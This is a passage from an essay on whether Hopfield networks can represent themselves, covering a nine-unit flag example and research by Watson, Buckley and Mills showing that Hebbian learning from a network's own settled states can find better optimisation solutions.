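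So far, the flag is a separate monitor, much like the second state in a higher-order theory. One could call the nine units a single state, but Levine objects to a similar move by Kriegel, arguing that calling two states one does not make them one. Kriegel answers that the parts must form a complex, like the atoms in a molecule, and not just a collection.

The librarian can meet this demand by connecting the flag in both directions, so that it influences the other units and has to settle along with them. In this nine-unit network, +++−+−−− with the flag at + is a settled state, because each unit's field supports its current value. The flag is now part of the state and conveys something false about the whole, so a settled state can, in a reasonable sense, represent itself incorrectly.

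On a consumer theory, however, the state represents itself because the program uses the flag, not because the state has settled. If the librarian removed the program, the nine units would settle as before, but the flag would no longer represent anything. The flag has the same value, and the program uses it in the same way, whether the connection runs in one direction or both. Where one draws the boundary determines whether one says that the state represents itself or that a monitor represents the state, but it does not change what the flag means.

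### Networks that learn from their own settled states

When applied to Hopfield networks, the term "self-modelling" describes the whole network, not a single state. In *Optimisation in ‘Self-modelling’ Complex Adaptive Systems*, Watson, Buckley and Mills (2011) use it for a system that forms an associative memory of its own attractors.

The procedure begins with weights that encode a problem, as the host's weights encode how well the guests get on. *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* describes three steps, which the researcher repeats many times. The network starts in a random state, it settles, and the Hebbian rule then adds a small contribution from the settled state to the weights. Unlearning subtracts such a contribution instead. The network's own settled states serve as the patterns it stores, so nobody has to supply any.

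If the network learns too fast, this can entrench the first solution it finds, even a poor one. Suppose that the host's network first settles into −+++−−−+, a seating plan that scores 12, and then learns it at twice the strength of an ordinary stored pattern. This mixture and its mirror image become the only settled states. The host will then get the same mediocre plan from every start, sometimes with the tables swapped, although plans that score 20 exist.

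*Neural coordination can be enhanced by occasional interruption of normal firing patterns* (2014) lists four conditions for the method to work: the network must have many attractors, it must start from many different states, it must spend most of its time in settled states, and its weights must change slowly. Lower-energy attractors tend to have larger basins, so the network visits them more often and strengthens them more.

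Watson, Mills and Buckley measured the effect in *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components*, using a network of 100 units divided into 20 modules of five. The weight between two units was 1 if they were in the same module and 0.01 if they were not. Any state in which the units within each module have the same sign is settled, so there are 2²⁰, or about a million, settled states. In the two best ones, all 100 units have the same sign.

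| | Without learning | With slow learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of runs before first reaching a best state | 1,010 | 76 |
| Share of runs that end in a best state | 0.08% | 95.8% after 150 rounds of learning |

The researchers scored every state by the original weights, so learning could not improve a state's score just by changing the weights. They also tested a network of 120 units with random positive and negative connections. After 500 rounds of learning, its most common final state scored better than 99.56% of the states it had reached before learning.

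Learning enlarges the basin of a best state before the network has ever reached it, so frequent visits to good states cannot be the whole explanation. In the modular network, the weak links make any two modules agree slightly more often than they disagree. Only some modules agree in each settled state, but the Hebbian rule adds up this slight tendency over many runs. The weights come to favour the state in which all 20 modules agree, although no earlier run ended there.

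Watson, Buckley and Mills (2009), in *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks*, point out that this mechanism produces spurious states in an associative memory. They regard these states as reasonable "predictions" of good states that the network has not yet visited. A combination that nobody stored may be useless for recalling memories but still be the solution needed in an optimisation problem.

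The predictions can also be wrong. In one of the 2009 experiments, the researchers arranged the units in a ring, with stronger links between neighbours. At a low learning rate the network eventually found the best state, but when they doubled the rate it ended with a single attractor that was not the best. Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025), in *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks*, likewise note that the last remaining attractor is not necessarily the lowest point of the original energy.

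### Where the model is

The 2009 report treats the weights as the sum of an original part, which expresses the problem, and a learned part. The learned part records how often each pair of units agreed across all the settled states that the network visited. Watson and colleagues describe this part as a model of the original network's attractors. *Evolutionary Connectionism* likewise explains the name "self-modelling" by saying that the changes to the connections form the memory. So if there is a model, it is in the learned weights.

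Unlike a vector that represents only itself, such a model can be wrong about the network, because the learned weights and the original network are different things. If the learned weights are meant to lead the network to its best original states, the host's fast-learning network has a bad model, since its learned weights favour a plan that scores 12.

Whether the learned weights represent anything is less clear. Weber and colleagues prefer the name "self-optimization" to avoid unresolved debates about whether internal models exist and whether they represent. There is good reason for this caution, because Watson, Mills and Buckley show that the same changes occur when self-interested agents adjust their own relationships. If people strengthen their ties with those who already agree with them and weaken their ties with those who do not, they follow the Hebbian rule without intending to. The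 group can then get better at resolving its conflicts even though nobody in it has built or consults a model.

The two cases could differ on a function-based theory. An engineer may choose this kind of learning because the record of past settled states helps the network reach better ones. The record then has a function, and a fault in it can count as a misrepresentation. If the agents change their ties only for immediate gain, and neither selection nor design favours the effect on the group, the record has no such function.

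No single settled state contains the model in either case. Each state contributes to the weights, but it is only one of many that the original network could have produced. The last state gives the least information about the others. Once learning has removed every attractor except one and its mirror image, the network settles into one of these two whatever its starting state, and the final vector does not show which other states it used to settle into.
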